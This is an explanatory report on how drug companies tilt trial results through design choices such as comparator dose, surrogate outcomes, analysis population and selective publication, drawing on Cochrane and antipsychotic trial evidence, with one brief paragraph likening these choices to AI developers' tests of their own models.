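# How industry sponsors shape drug trial results through design choices, and the same choices in AI developers' tests of their own models

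## What a sponsor decides in a drug trial

A randomised controlled trial is an experiment that assigns patients to treatments at random. Regulators rely on such trials to decide whether a company may sell a new drug, and doctors rely on them to choose among drugs already on the market. A trial's sponsor pays for it and usually controls its design, its data or both. The sponsor is very often the company that makes the drug.

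Company-funded trials reach favourable results about 1.27 times as often as other trials, according to a pooled comparison summarised in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (Sismondo, 2021). A sponsor can tilt a result without falsifying data by choosing which patients to enrol, what to compare the drug with, how long to follow the patients and which findings to publish. This report calls a choice that can shift a study's result in this way a design lever.

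### How a randomised trial works

Many patients get better whatever they take. If 70 of 100 people with back pain improve on a new pill, nobody can tell from that alone how many the pill helped. A trial therefore needs a control group, which shows what would have happened without the pill or with a different one. The control group's treatment, called the comparator, can be a placebo (a dummy that looks like the real drug), a rival drug or usual care. A trial that compares two active drugs is called a head-to-head trial.

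The two groups have to be alike at the start. If doctors chose who got which treatment, they might steer frailer patients towards the one they trust, and that group would then do worse for reasons unrelated to the drug. Random assignment, usually by computer, removes that choice. With enough patients, it evens out age and severity of illness, as well as traits nobody thought to measure. It fails if the staff who enrol patients can find out which treatment comes next. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025), a guide to writing trial plans, gives the example of sealed envelopes that staff can read by holding them up to a light.

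Blinding keeps the groups alike after the trial starts. In a fully blinded trial, the patients, their doctors and the people who measure the results don't know who is taking which treatment. Without blinding, patients on the new drug may report more relief because they expect it, and staff may try harder to get missing results from one group than from the other. *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), guidance from the FDA, the US drug regulator, mentions both risks. If one drug is a tablet and the other an injection, the trial can still be blinded by giving every patient a tablet and an injection, one of which is a dummy.

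Researchers then observe the patients for a set period, the follow-up, and compare the groups on the primary outcome. The trial's written plan, the protocol, names this measure in advance as the one that decides whether the trial succeeded. Naming only one limits the risk of a false positive. By convention, a difference is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 per cent of the time. A researcher who compares two identical treatments on ten unrelated measures therefore has about a 40 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one significant difference. But Hróbjartsson and colleagues cite a sample of trials published between 2002 and 2008 in which half the protocols named no primary outcome.

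Random assignment guards against differences between the groups before treatment, but it has no bearing on whether the comparison was worth making. Suppose a company randomly assigns a thousand patients to either a full dose of its own drug or half the usual dose of a rival. The groups are balanced, the blinding holds, the statistics are correct, and it is true that the new drug at full dose beats the old one at half dose. But a reader would be wrong to conclude from this that the new drug is better. Too low a dose of the rival drug exaggerates the new drug's relative benefit, as Hróbjartsson and colleagues point out, and too high a dose hides its relative harms.

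### An invented trial, from protocol to publication

In this invented example, a company has a new pill for high blood pressure. Doctors already have an older, cheaper pill that works reasonably well. All the figures below are also invented.

The company first chooses what question the trial will answer. It could ask whether its pill works better than an older one, or only whether it works better than a placebo. The placebo question is legitimate, but a pill weaker than its rivals can still pass that test. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* (Akl and Khamis, 2019) cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared the drug with a placebo, another drug from the same company, or the same drug at a different dose. These trials don't show which company's drug a doctor should prescribe.

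If the company does want a head-to-head trial, it must next decide which *patients* to admit. It might exclude people over 70 or with kidney disease, for their own protection, but its pill will then cause fewer side effects in the trial than in ordinary practice. Or it might recruit people whose blood pressure stayed high on the older pill, since they need something new. The FDA guidance warns that this second choice favours the new treatment, although the finding still holds for such patients.

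The company can choose its *comparator* from several older pills. It picks the one that doctors prescribe most. This is a natural choice, but it avoids a comparison with a less popular pill that works better.

The sponsor also chooses the *dose*. The protocol fixes the older pill at its usual starting dose, because most patients take that dose. Doctors may raise the dose of the new pill in patients who respond poorly, so only the new pill benefits from adjustment.

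Of the sponsor's choices, the *outcome* has the largest effect on the trial's cost. Patients care about strokes and heart attacks, but these are rare, and a trial that counted them would need many thousands of people and several years. The company measures blood pressure instead, and makes the share of patients who reach a target pressure its primary outcome. Blood pressure is a surrogate outcome, a measure such as a lab result, scan or pressure reading that stands in for an event patients feel. The surrogate favours the product if the pill improves the reading more than it improves health. At worst, the reading improves while health worsens. Doctors once prescribed heart-rhythm drugs called class 1C antiarrhythmics to prevent cardiac arrest, after the FDA had accepted a surrogate outcome as evidence. A large randomised trial then found that patients on the drugs died 2.54 times as often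 as patients not taking them, according to *Industry Sponsorship bias* in the Catalog of Bias, an Oxford reference work.

Harms are also outcomes, and the number a trial records depends on how staff check for them. Staff who ask every patient about dizziness will record more cases than staff who wait for patients to mention it.

The company sets the *length* at twelve weeks, which is enough time for blood pressure to fall but too short to reveal any harm that takes six months to develop. Timing can also determine which drug looks more effective. In the FDA guidance's example of two painkillers for dental pain, giving more weight to pain relief in the early hours favours the fast-acting drug over the longer-lasting one, and giving more weight to the later hours does the reverse.

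Once the results are in, the company turns to the *analysis*. Each group had 500 patients. On the new pill, 300 reached the target and 100 stopped early because it made them dizzy. On the older pill, 325 reached the target and 20 stopped early. None of the patients who stopped early reached the target.

| Who counts | New pill at target | Older pill at target |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned to the pill | 300 of 500 (60%) | 325 of 500 (65%) |
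| Only those who kept taking it | 300 of 400 (75%) | 325 of 480 (68%) |

The older pill is ahead on the first line, and the new pill is ahead on the second by a statistically significant amount. Neither line contains an error. The first estimates what happens when a doctor prescribes the pill, and the second estimates roughly what happens when a patient tolerates it. An honest analyst could be interested in either. But the second leaves out the patients who did worst on the new pill, and it breaks the balance that random assignment created. This is why Hróbjartsson and colleagues want the protocol to state beforehand which effect the trial is meant to estimate.

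The company can also succeed with the less flattering line by running a non-inferiority trial, which has to show only that the new drug is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. Suppose earlier trials show that the older pill reliably brings at least 20 more patients in every hundred to the target than a placebo does. The margin then cannot exceed 20 points, since a drug that much worse than the older pill might do nothing at all. Choosing a margin below that ceiling is partly a matter of judgment. In the invented trial, the new pill brings 5 fewer patients in every hundred to the target than the older one. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of differences reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 1 point in the new pill's favour to 11 points against it. The pill is therefore non-inferior with a margin of 12 points, because the interval excludes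 a deficit that large, but the same data fail with a margin of 10.

Careless conduct can help a sponsor in a non-inferiority trial, although it usually hurts one that is trying to show a difference. If patients in both groups forget their pills, the groups' results become more alike, which makes the new drug more likely to appear non-inferior. The FDA guidance warns that a trial unable to tell good drugs from bad ones may find an ineffective drug non-inferior.

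The sponsor's last decision is about *publication*. A company with one clearly favourable trial and one ambiguous trial might write up the first for a leading journal and post the second in a public registry, where few doctors will look. Hróbjartsson and colleagues conclude that unfavourable results go unpublished mainly because investigators and sponsors do not submit them, and only secondarily because journals reject them. Academic investigators sometimes report less than companies do. Of 326 trials whose protocols were approved in 2012, a fifth were still unpublished ten years later. Industry sponsors had posted results in a registry for 84 per cent of their trials, compared with 16 per cent for academic investigators.

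According to Sismondo, companies and their subcontractors design, run, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials. Some 70 to 75 per cent of the industry's spending on trials goes to contract research organisations, which run trials for a fee. The academic listed first on the article may have had limited influence over it.

### Fabrication, concealment and design choice

The design choices in the hypothetical trial favour the product without requiring anyone to lie. The data are real, and the article describes the set-up openly. Such choices differ from fabrication, which means reporting data that do not exist or altering data that do. They also differ from concealment, which means withholding known results, for instance by not publishing an unfavourable trial or by replacing a failed primary outcome with a successful one without saying so.

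Fabrication, concealment and slanted design choices are detected in different ways. Auditors can catch fabrication by checking patients' records. To find concealment, researchers compare what a company gave regulators or ethics committees with what it later published, or read internal documents made public through lawsuits. Lisa Bero, who studies sponsor influence, described both methods at the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023). A design choice is often stated in the published article, but to recognize that it is unfair, a reader has to know, for example, what dose of the older drug would have been fair.

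Scholars draw the line between design choice and concealment in different places. Sismondo lists trial design and selective publication as separate mechanisms, and classes the omission of side effects with scientific misconduct. Catalog of Bias puts badly chosen doses and unpublished trials under a single heading. Akl and Khamis exclude falsification but include discrepancies between a company's internal documents and its articles. The classification can also depend on what the sponsor knew. If the invented company picked twelve weeks because blood pressure settles by then, it made a design choice. Many people would call the same twelve weeks concealment if an earlier study had shown the company that patients' ankles begin to swell in the fourth month, even though the protocol would be identical.

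### Who pays, and when researchers began to ask

Industry pays for most drug trials in the areas that researchers have counted, though the figures are old. I.M. Matters' *Industry trial registrations indicate positive publication bias* (2010) covers 546 trials of five common types of drug, run between 2000 and 2006 and listed in a US registry. The main funder was a company in 63 per cent of them, a government in 14 per cent and a non-profit or other body in 23 per cent. Companies pay because they cannot sell a new drug without trials that show it to be safe and effective, and they stand to earn the money if the trials succeed. A failed trial can mean scrapping years of expensive work, according to Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results*, so the company has a strong interest in the result. But many of these trials might never happen without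 company money.

Suspicion of such evidence is more than a century old. Torald Sollmann, an American physician, served on a council of the American Medical Association that examined manufacturers' claims. *The Crucial Test of Therapeutic Evidence* (Sollmann, 1917) reprints the council's exchange with a prominent doctor after a company submitted his letter praising its iodine preparation. When the council asked for details, the doctor replied that he had sent back about five sixths of the capsules because he lacked time to test them. Sollmann thought that doctors who wrote such reports did more to establish a drug's commercial value than its scientific value, and that nobody could judge the reports while companies kept them secret. As a remedy, he proposed what he called the "blind test", an early form of blinding.

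Systematic counting came much later. In 1980 Elina Hemminki, a Finnish health services researcher, showed that studies companies had submitted to licensing authorities were less likely to be published if they had looked for adverse effects, according to *Hemminki E (1980)* in the James Lind Library, an online collection on the history of treatment testing. The library's *Additional Methods* lists landmark works on sponsor bias, and the earliest of them to compare trials' results by source of funding dates from 1986. Sismondo counts hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

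Companies that develop AI models make comparable choices when they test their own products, such as which prompts to use, how many attempts to allow, which rival models to include and which scores to publish. The question of how much these choices affect the published results is newer, and there is much less evidence on it.

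## The Cochrane review: how often sponsored trials favour the sponsor

The figure of 1.27 comes from a review that Andreas Lundh and four colleagues wrote for Cochrane, an international organisation known for its systematic reviews, which gather and assess all the studies on a question. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) pooled 75 papers, each comparing the results of drug or medical device studies grouped by who paid for them. Sismondo puts the number of trials behind those papers at more than 8,000. The review is the largest attempt to measure the sponsorship effect, the difference between a product's results when its maker pays for the study and when someone else does.

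### What the reviewers found

Lundh and colleagues report their main findings as risk ratios. A risk ratio is the rate at which something happens in one group divided by the rate in another, so 1 means no difference. Here the first group is company-sponsored studies and the second is all others.

| What the reviewers compared | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) | Papers | Quality of evidence |
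|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable results on efficacy | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | No grade in the abstract |

Suppose that 50 of every 100 studies with other funding favour the product. At a risk ratio of 1.27, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would favour it, with a confidence interval of about 58 to 69. The 50 is invented, and a lower figure would give a smaller gap (30 in 100 would become 38). But at any starting figure, about a fifth of the sponsored studies' favourable results would disappear if those studies favoured the product only as often as the others. Some of these extra favourable results may be warranted, for instance if companies mostly pay to test drugs that already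 look likely to work.

The estimate has been fairly stable. The 2012 version of the review included 48 papers and reported a ratio of 1.32 (1.21 to 1.44), according to *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials*, the plan for a similar study of surgery.

The evidence on harms is much weaker. The Cochrane abstract describes sponsored and other studies as having "similar" harms results, but the confidence interval is wide: sponsored studies could report favourable harms results anywhere from about a third less often to almost three times as often as other studies. The analysis included only four papers, too few to show whether sponsorship makes a product look safer.

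The last two lines of the table concern what authors write about their results. If the conclusions matched the results in 80 of every 100 studies without industry sponsorship, they would match in about 66 of every 100 sponsored ones. An older study, *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (Als-Nielsen et al., 2003), found that company-funded trials had more favourable conclusions, which neither the treatment effect nor adverse events appeared to explain. It suggested biased interpretation as a possible reason. A doctor who reads only the conclusion of a sponsored trial may therefore get a more favourable impression than the results support.

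### Why the standard checks miss it

The evidence Lundh and colleagues gathered does not support the idea that companies get favourable results by running sloppier trials. Systematic reviewers judge each trial's risk of bias, meaning the chance that flaws in its methods distorted the result. Sponsored studies were no worse than others on four of the usual criteria: how researchers generated the random order, whether staff could foresee the next assignment, how completely researchers followed up the patients, and whether they reported outcomes selectively. Sponsored studies did better on blinding, where they had a low risk of bias 1.25 times as often as other studies (1.05 to 1.50, from 13 papers).

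Lundh and colleagues' most important conclusion is that an industry bias exists that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain. Doctors and guideline writers rely on those assessments to decide which trials to trust, but a good rating does little to protect them from this bias.

The invented blood-pressure trial would pass these checks if its randomisation, blinding, follow-up and reporting were sound, even though doctors could adjust only the new pill's dose. The standard criteria cover whether a trial's result correctly answers its question. They do not assess the choice of question, including what dose the rival drug should have had, whether a different rival would have been a harder test, or whether the company should have counted strokes.

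The choice of outcome may explain much of the gap. Falk Delgado and Falk Delgado (2017), in *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials*, looked at trials published in three leading medical journals between 2013 and 2015. Trials with for-profit funding had more favourable results, and the difference was mainly associated with the use of surrogate outcomes in drug trials.

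Methodologists consider such worries separately, under applicability, which means how well a result carries over to the patients and choices that doctors face. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson, who also led the SPIRIT guide, has presented an early version of a tool for judging conflicts of interest, the *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)*. Its grid links a sponsor's role in running or analysing a trial to risk of bias, and a sponsor's role in writing the protocol to applicability. A reviewer can therefore correctly rate a trial as having a low risk of bias even though the rival drug was underdosed.

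Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, is most concerned that no standard tool treats sponsorship itself as a risk of bias, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Some reviewers nonetheless count it. In a sample of 100 reviews that Hróbjartsson cites, 27 included commercial funding under "other bias" and five gave it its own heading. The ratings can be inconsistent. Hróbjartsson contrasts a review that rated every industry trial at high risk of bias, and its evidence as very low in quality, with a review of antidepressants that found no substantial difference by funding and rated the evidence for most comparisons of several drugs as moderate in quality. Marking down every company trial also penalises those in which the company chose a fair rival drug at a fair dose.

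### Comparing similar trials

Counting favourable results can also mislead, because companies may test different drugs, in different patients, from those that governments and charities test, and any of these differences could push the ratio above 1. Researchers can get round this problem by comparing only trials that address roughly the same question. Meta-analyses already group such trials, since each one combines the results of several similar trials into a single estimate. A meta-epidemiological study compares the trials within each of many meta-analyses to test whether those with some feature, such as company funding, show larger effects than the others.

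Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues (2023), in *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials*, pooled eight such studies, which covered 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials. They compared commercially funded trials with the others using a ratio of odds ratios. The odds of a relapse, for example, are the number of patients who relapse divided by the number who do not. An odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by the odds in the control group, so a figure below 1 favours the drug. The ratio of odds ratios divides the odds ratio in commercially funded trials by the odds ratio in the others. A result below 1 means that the commercially funded trials show the larger benefit.

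The overall ratio was 0.95 (interval 0.85 to 1.06), a slight exaggeration in commercially funded trials that chance could easily explain. But the eight studies examined two different things. Those that looked only at whether a company had paid gave a ratio of 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17), if anything the opposite effect. Those that looked at whether the funder was in a position to influence the trial gave 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97).

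Nejstgaard and colleagues describe 0.88 as a 12 per cent exaggeration, but this applies to the odds ratio, and how much it matters for patients depends on how well the drug works. Suppose half the patients on placebo relapse. If a good drug has an odds ratio of 0.50 in independent trials, about 33 in 100 treated patients relapse. In trials open to the funder's influence, the odds ratio would be 0.44 and about 31 would relapse, which hardly matters. If a weak drug has an odds ratio of 0.90 in independent trials, about 47 in 100 relapse. In trials open to the funder's influence, about 44 would relapse, which more than doubles the drug's apparent benefit, from under 3 patients in 100 to almost 6.

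The 0.88 is somewhat tentative. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned the split in advance, and the two groups differed by more than chance would readily explain (p = 0.02). But they sorted the eight studies by aim, and the groups may have differed in other ways too. Nejstgaard and colleagues also call for confirmation, partly because their results do not match earlier findings.

The same group has started a larger project, COMFIT (Commercial Funding in Trials), to settle the matter. Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues describe it in *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*. The project combines data that researchers shared from 17 meta-epidemiological studies. Seven of these had never published an analysis of funding, so the pooled data are less likely to over-represent striking results. With overlaps removed, the database holds 554 meta-analyses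 and 4,936 trials, though 35 per cent of the trials do not report who paid.

Nejstgaard, Clayton and colleagues report a preliminary COMFIT figure of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) in *Association Between Commercial Funding and Estimated Intervention Effects in Randomized Trials*. It comes from the largest of the 17 studies, which has about a fifth of the data. The figure concerns commercial funding as such, for which the 2023 review found no exaggeration, so the two estimates conflict somewhat. The main result does not appear to be out yet. The *Annual Report 2025* of Cochrane Denmark & CEBMO, the group's research centre, lists one article that year with Nejstgaard as first author, on another subject.

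### How both findings can be true

A 27 per cent surplus of favourable results is compatible with an average exaggeration that may be close to zero, because the two methods measure different things. A sponsor's choice of comparator can increase the surplus without changing the average exaggeration.

In another invented example, companies and public funders each run 100 trials of similar drugs. Whoever pays, the drugs beat a placebo in 90 per cent of placebo trials and beat a rival drug in 30 per cent of head-to-head trials. The only difference is that companies choose a placebo more often.

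| | Placebo trials | Favourable | Head-to-head trials | Favourable | Total favourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company funding | 80 | 72 | 20 | 6 | 78 |
| Public funding | 50 | 45 | 50 | 15 | 60 |

Counting favourable results gives a risk ratio of 1.3 for industry-sponsored trials compared with other trials. A meta-analysis, though, would normally group placebo trials separately from head-to-head trials, and within each group results don't differ by funder. This grouping removes confounding by type of comparator, but it also removes any effect sponsors have on results by choosing between a placebo and a rival drug. The 2023 review is therefore more useful to a reader comparing a company trial with a public trial of the same two drugs, while the Cochrane figure is more relevant to why published research as a whole is so favourable to new products.

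A risk ratio of 1.27 does not show by itself that sponsors chose easy comparisons, because companies could produce the same ratio by picking better drugs to test. Grouping similar trials does not remove the effect of every design choice, since two trials of the same pair of drugs can still differ in dose or length. The gap between sponsored and other trials of the same drug may also be larger in some fields. The economist Tamar Oostrom found that psychiatric drugs looked about 50 per cent more effective in trials their makers had funded, according to Health Tech World's *Bias found when drug manufacturers fund clinical trials* (2024).

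### Null results from 2025 and 2026

Two recent studies found no link between sponsorship and results, though neither is strong evidence against one. The larger, *Sponsorship Bias in Randomised Controlled Trials on Postoperative Pain* (Rufato, Prado and colleagues, 2026), examined 430 trials on pain after wisdom tooth removal, a standard setting for testing painkillers. It found no significant association between sponsorship and positive results (p = 0.241). Rufato and colleagues take this to suggest that sponsored and unsponsored trials are about equally reliable.

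Their own counts are less reassuring. Of the sponsored trials with a statistical test, 111 of 127 (87 per cent) found a significant effect on pain, compared with 76 of 98 unsponsored ones (78 per cent). The risk ratio is about 1.13, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.99 to 1.28, so the data are consistent with no effect and, just barely, with Cochrane's 1.27. The overall test also included 202 trials whose funding was unclear or unreported, which may have obscured the difference.

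Sponsored and unsponsored trials also differed in design. Placebo comparisons appeared in 113 of 128 sponsored trials (88 per cent) and 57 of 98 unsponsored trials (58 per cent). The invented table has the same kind of difference, although many of the real sponsored trials had several groups and may also have tested a rival drug. The median sponsored trial had 199 patients and the median unsponsored trial had 60. Larger trials are better science and detect real effects more often, so size alone could give sponsors more significant results without any bias.

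The other null result is about digital therapy for insomnia, which patients follow through an app or website. *Industry sponsorship bias in randomized controlled trials of digital cognitive behavioral therapy* (Kakazu, Assis and colleagues, 2025) scored 28 comparisons from 0, for no link to the therapy's developer, to 4, for a study whose authors all worked there. The score did not correlate significantly with the size of the benefit. But only 12 of the comparisons had any link to a developer, and only one scored 4, so the analysis could have missed a moderate effect. Weak comparators were also the norm regardless of funding. Of the 28 control groups, 23 received minimal help, such as advice on sleep habits, or no treatment, so developers had little room to choose a weaker comparator than everyone else.

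Unlike Lundh and colleagues, Kakazu and colleagues found that studies with a developer's involvement had lower methodological quality. Results also vary by field. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* lists 11 studies of sponsorship in surgery, of which five found a significant association and six did not.

### What CONSORT and TACIT ask about funders

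If the funder's influence matters more than its money, as the 0.88 suggests, readers need to know what the funder did. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) explains the 2025 version of CONSORT, a 30-item checklist for articles that report randomised trials. The checklist now requires authors to name the sources of funding and other support, such as free drugs, and to describe the funders' role in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting of the trial. Authors must also declare their own conflicts of interest.

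EQUATOR Network's *5a. Funding* recommends that articles state whether the funder had the final say over any stage of the trial and what the researchers did to limit its influence. If the funder had no direct involvement, the article should state that too. Of 200 trials published in 2015, 178 had a funding statement, but half of the articles did not mention the funder's role. Among 54 trials that reported only non-profit funding, 26 had undisclosed money from a for-profit organisation. In a survey covering 200 trials funded entirely by industry, the funder had helped design 87 per cent and analyse 73 per cent.

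CONSORT improves reporting, but Hopewell and colleagues stress that it is not a test of quality. It requires authors to describe the comparator in enough detail for others to replicate it, so an article can meet that requirement by fully reporting an unfairly low comparator dose.

TACIT, the tool Hróbjartsson presented, is for people who write systematic reviews. Lundh, Boutron and colleagues explain in *Development of a Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* that reviewers answer a series of questions to decide whether a trial raises "notable concern". They judge the funders first, then the main academic researchers, then the trial as a whole, and record whether they had enough information to decide. In the early version that Hróbjartsson presented, a trial generally raised concern if a company had an important role at any stage, such as writing the protocol or analysing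 the data. Cochrane's *Tool for Addressing Conflicts of Interest in Trials (TACIT)* offers reviewers an unpublished version, with a paper due for submission in early 2026.

A reviewer can then repeat the analysis without the trials of concern and see whether the answer changes. This avoids treating company money as proof of bias, but it needs enough other trials. Hróbjartsson puts industry's share of drug trials at 69 per cent, and for a new drug that only its maker has tested, there may be no trials left to analyse.

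## Doses in head-to-head trials of antipsychotics

One innocent explanation for the sponsorship effect is that companies pay to test drugs that are already likely to win. Antipsychotic trials can test this, because rival companies have compared the same pairs of drugs. If sponsors just chose to test the better drug, the same drug would win whichever company paid.

Antipsychotics treat schizophrenia, an illness with "positive" symptoms, such as hallucinations and delusions, and "negative" ones, such as apathy and social withdrawal. Older antipsychotics such as haloperidol often cause movement side effects, including tremor, stiffness and restlessness. Second-generation drugs, which cause fewer of these side effects, reached the market in the 1990s. They include olanzapine (Eli Lilly), risperidone (Janssen) and ziprasidone (Pfizer).

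### The same drugs, different winners

For *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) searched a medical database up to September 2003, and the proceedings of conferences that team members had attended, for randomised head-to-head trials of second-generation antipsychotics. They found 42 reports. Nine of the trials had no company funding, and one had some company money but no company input into its data. A company that made one of the drugs had paid for all or part of the other 32. Thirty of these had an abstract, which busy doctors often read instead of the article.

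The team replaced the drugs' names in the abstracts with "DRUG A" and "DRUG B" and hid the doses. Two physicians who did not know who had sponsored each trial then rated which drug each abstract favoured. They rated 27 of the 30 abstracts (90 per cent) as favouring the sponsor's drug, including 19 of the 21 that had been peer reviewed. They never disagreed about which drug came out ahead.

Some of these wins were narrow. On the six-point scale that Heres and colleagues used, the lowest score in the sponsor's favour meant the two drugs were about equal but the sponsor's had minor advantages. The physicians did not rate the independent trials, so the 90 per cent has no comparison group and cannot be converted into a risk ratio like Cochrane's.

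Heres and colleagues remarked that "whichever company sponsors the trial produces the better antipsychotic drug." *Comparison of Schizophrenia Drugs Often Favors Firm Funding Study*, a Washington Post article (Vedantam, 2006), reports that all five of Lilly's trials of olanzapine against risperidone favoured olanzapine, while three of Janssen's four trials of the same pair favoured risperidone. Olanzapine cannot be both better and worse overall than risperidone, so the theory that companies tend to sponsor trials of drugs that are already better does not explain this pattern.

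Sara Corya, a medical director at Lilly, told Vedantam that conflicting results do not cancel each other out but help doctors understand the strengths of different drugs. This is partly reasonable, since some of the trials measured memory or weight gain rather than overall symptoms, and two abstracts can name different winners without contradiction if they are about different outcomes. But it does not explain why the outcomes on which a drug did well appeared so regularly in its own maker's trials.

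### How the dose can decide the winner

Two members of the team, who knew who the sponsors were, then read the full reports for anything that could have helped the sponsor's drug. They often found problems with the dose.

By the mid-1990s, studies suggested that risperidone worked best at 4 to 8 mg a day, and that higher doses caused more movement side effects without working better. Janssen's trials used 2 to 6 mg. Its competitors' trials consistently used higher doses of risperidone, and in several of them doctors could go up to 10 or 12 mg.

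A high maximum dose can make a drug look worse in a trial even if doctors aren't required to reach it. When a patient improves slowly, the doctor raises the dose. Above the useful range, a higher dose does little more for hallucinations but may make the patient stiff or restless, and some patients stop treatment. Analysts commonly carry a dropout's last score forward to the end of the trial, so a patient who leaves in the second week counts as barely improved. The drug then looks harder to tolerate and may look less effective too. Some trials also set 4 mg as the minimum, so doctors could not go below it when side effects appeared.

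Companies had some excuse for the doses they chose. Heres and colleagues accept that evidence on risperidone's best dose was probably unavailable when the earliest trials began. Many trials also used the dose range in the manufacturer's own package insert.

Too low a dose can make a rival drug look less effective than it is. Some trials capped olanzapine at 15 mg a day, below the 20 mg that Heres and colleagues considered most effective. Clozapine is often reserved for patients whom other drugs have not helped. Its average dose was below 400 mg a day in several trials, although other studies had found 600 or even 900 mg highly effective in such patients.

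Ziprasidone's maker compared it with amisulpride at only 100 to 200 mg a day. That dose suits patients with mainly negative symptoms, but positive symptoms need 400 to 800 mg, and the trial report left out positive symptoms. Even so, *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* found that fewer patients on amisulpride than on ziprasidone dropped out for lack of effect.

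The speed of dose increases can also affect a trial's results. Doctors have to raise the doses of risperidone, clozapine and sertindole in steps, but they don't have to do this with olanzapine. If a drug takes two weeks to reach its working dose, a six-week trial tests it at that dose for only four weeks. Raising the dose faster allows more time at the working dose but makes side effects more likely.

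In *Design and Reporting Modifications in Industry-Sponsored Comparative Psychopharmacology Trials*, Safer (2002) found antidepressant trials in which the sponsor raised the rival drug's dose unusually fast. In one, more than half the patients on fluoxetine, the rival drug, were taking 40 mg a day by the third week. A different trial compared paroxetine with the older drug amitriptyline. Patients took amitriptyline twice a day, and it made them very sleepy in the daytime. Safer picked these examples to illustrate each tactic, so they don't show how common the tactics were.

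Newer evidence supports some of these criticisms more than others. *Antipsychotic dose and efficacy for acute schizophrenia spectrum disorders* (Furukawa, Lin and colleagues, 2026) combined 131 trials with 40,715 patients to estimate how each drug's effect changes with its dose. Risperidone's benefit levels off at 3 to 5 mg, so 10 or 12 mg was well above what most patients needed. Olanzapine's benefit levels off between 8 and 15 mg, depending on the statistical assumptions, so the 15 mg cap probably reduced its benefit only slightly. Clozapine's effect was still increasing at 600 mg, but that estimate comes from a single trial of 48 people.

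### Two equal drugs, two winners

In an invented example, drug A and drug B are identical in everything but name. Both behave as follows:

| Dose | Patients in 100 who improve | Patients in 100 with movement side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Too low | 40 | 5 |
| Right | 60 | 10 |
| Too high | 50 | 30 |

Fewer patients improve at the highest dose because more of them stop taking the drug before it has had time to work.

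In one trial, the maker of drug A gives its own drug at the right dose and lets doctors raise the dose of drug B too far. Drug A wins by 60 to 50, with a third of the side effects. In another, the maker of drug B gives its own drug at the right dose and caps the dose of drug A too low. Drug B wins by 60 to 40, and its maker mentions near the end of the article that side effects were slightly more common with drug B. With 250 patients in each group, both wins are statistically significant.

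Averaging the two trials gives the wrong result. Drug A is 10 points ahead in one and 20 behind in the other, so drug B appears 5 points better on average. If drug A's maker had run three trials like its first for every one by its competitor, drug A would appear 2.5 points better. A reader needs a trial with both drugs at the right dose to see that they are equal.

### Entry criteria, margins and side effects

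Heres and colleagues also questioned which patients entered the trials. Risperidone had been in use for more than five years when several newer drugs were first compared with it. Some of the patients may already have tried it without success, and giving it to them again favours the newer drug. The reports rarely stated whether the trials had excluded such patients.

Another problem was the choice of patients described as resistant to treatment. One trial comparing clozapine with risperidone accepted people who could not tolerate earlier drugs as well as people whom those drugs had not helped. People who could not tolerate one drug may do well on many others, so including them can hide clozapine's advantage in people whom little else helps.

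Some non-inferiority margins were very lenient. In two trials, the new drug could pass if it kept just over 60 per cent of the improvement seen with the rival. If patients on the rival improved by 20 points on a symptom scale, for example, the confidence interval had only to rule out an improvement of less than about 12 points on the new drug. But patients can improve on a placebo too. If they improved by 14 points on average, a drug with no effect of its own could pass in a large enough trial.

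Unwelcome results sometimes appeared only in a brief sentence at the end of the results section, or not at all. Some reports gave no information on well-known side effects, such as weight gain on olanzapine or a rise in the hormone prolactin on amisulpride. The abstract of a trial of quetiapine against risperidone described in detail a significant difference in movement side effects that favoured the sponsor's drug. It also mentioned side effects that were worse on the sponsor's drug, but not whether those differences were significant.

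How staff ask about side effects can matter more than how authors report them. According to Safer, the share of patients reporting sexual side effects in studies of a common class of antidepressants ranged from 2 to 73 per cent, depending mainly on whether staff asked an open question or a detailed one. Makers of these drugs tended to ask open questions, while competitors whose products had fewer such effects asked detailed ones.

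Heres and colleagues call their analysis speculative and stress that it does not prove that the design choices produced the results. They say that only repeating a trial without the suspected flaw could test whether the flaw mattered. They consider most of the problems subtle, do not think that sponsors set out to mislead, and praise the methods of many company trials. The nine trials without company funding had between 9 and 113 patients per group, and some were too small to detect real differences.

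They suggest that a company planning a head-to-head trial ask the rival drug's maker to recommend a dose range and a schedule for increasing the dose. Failing that, the company could consult outside experts and name them in the article, or have a regulator review the protocol before the trial starts.

### Arthritis drugs and the dispute over haloperidol

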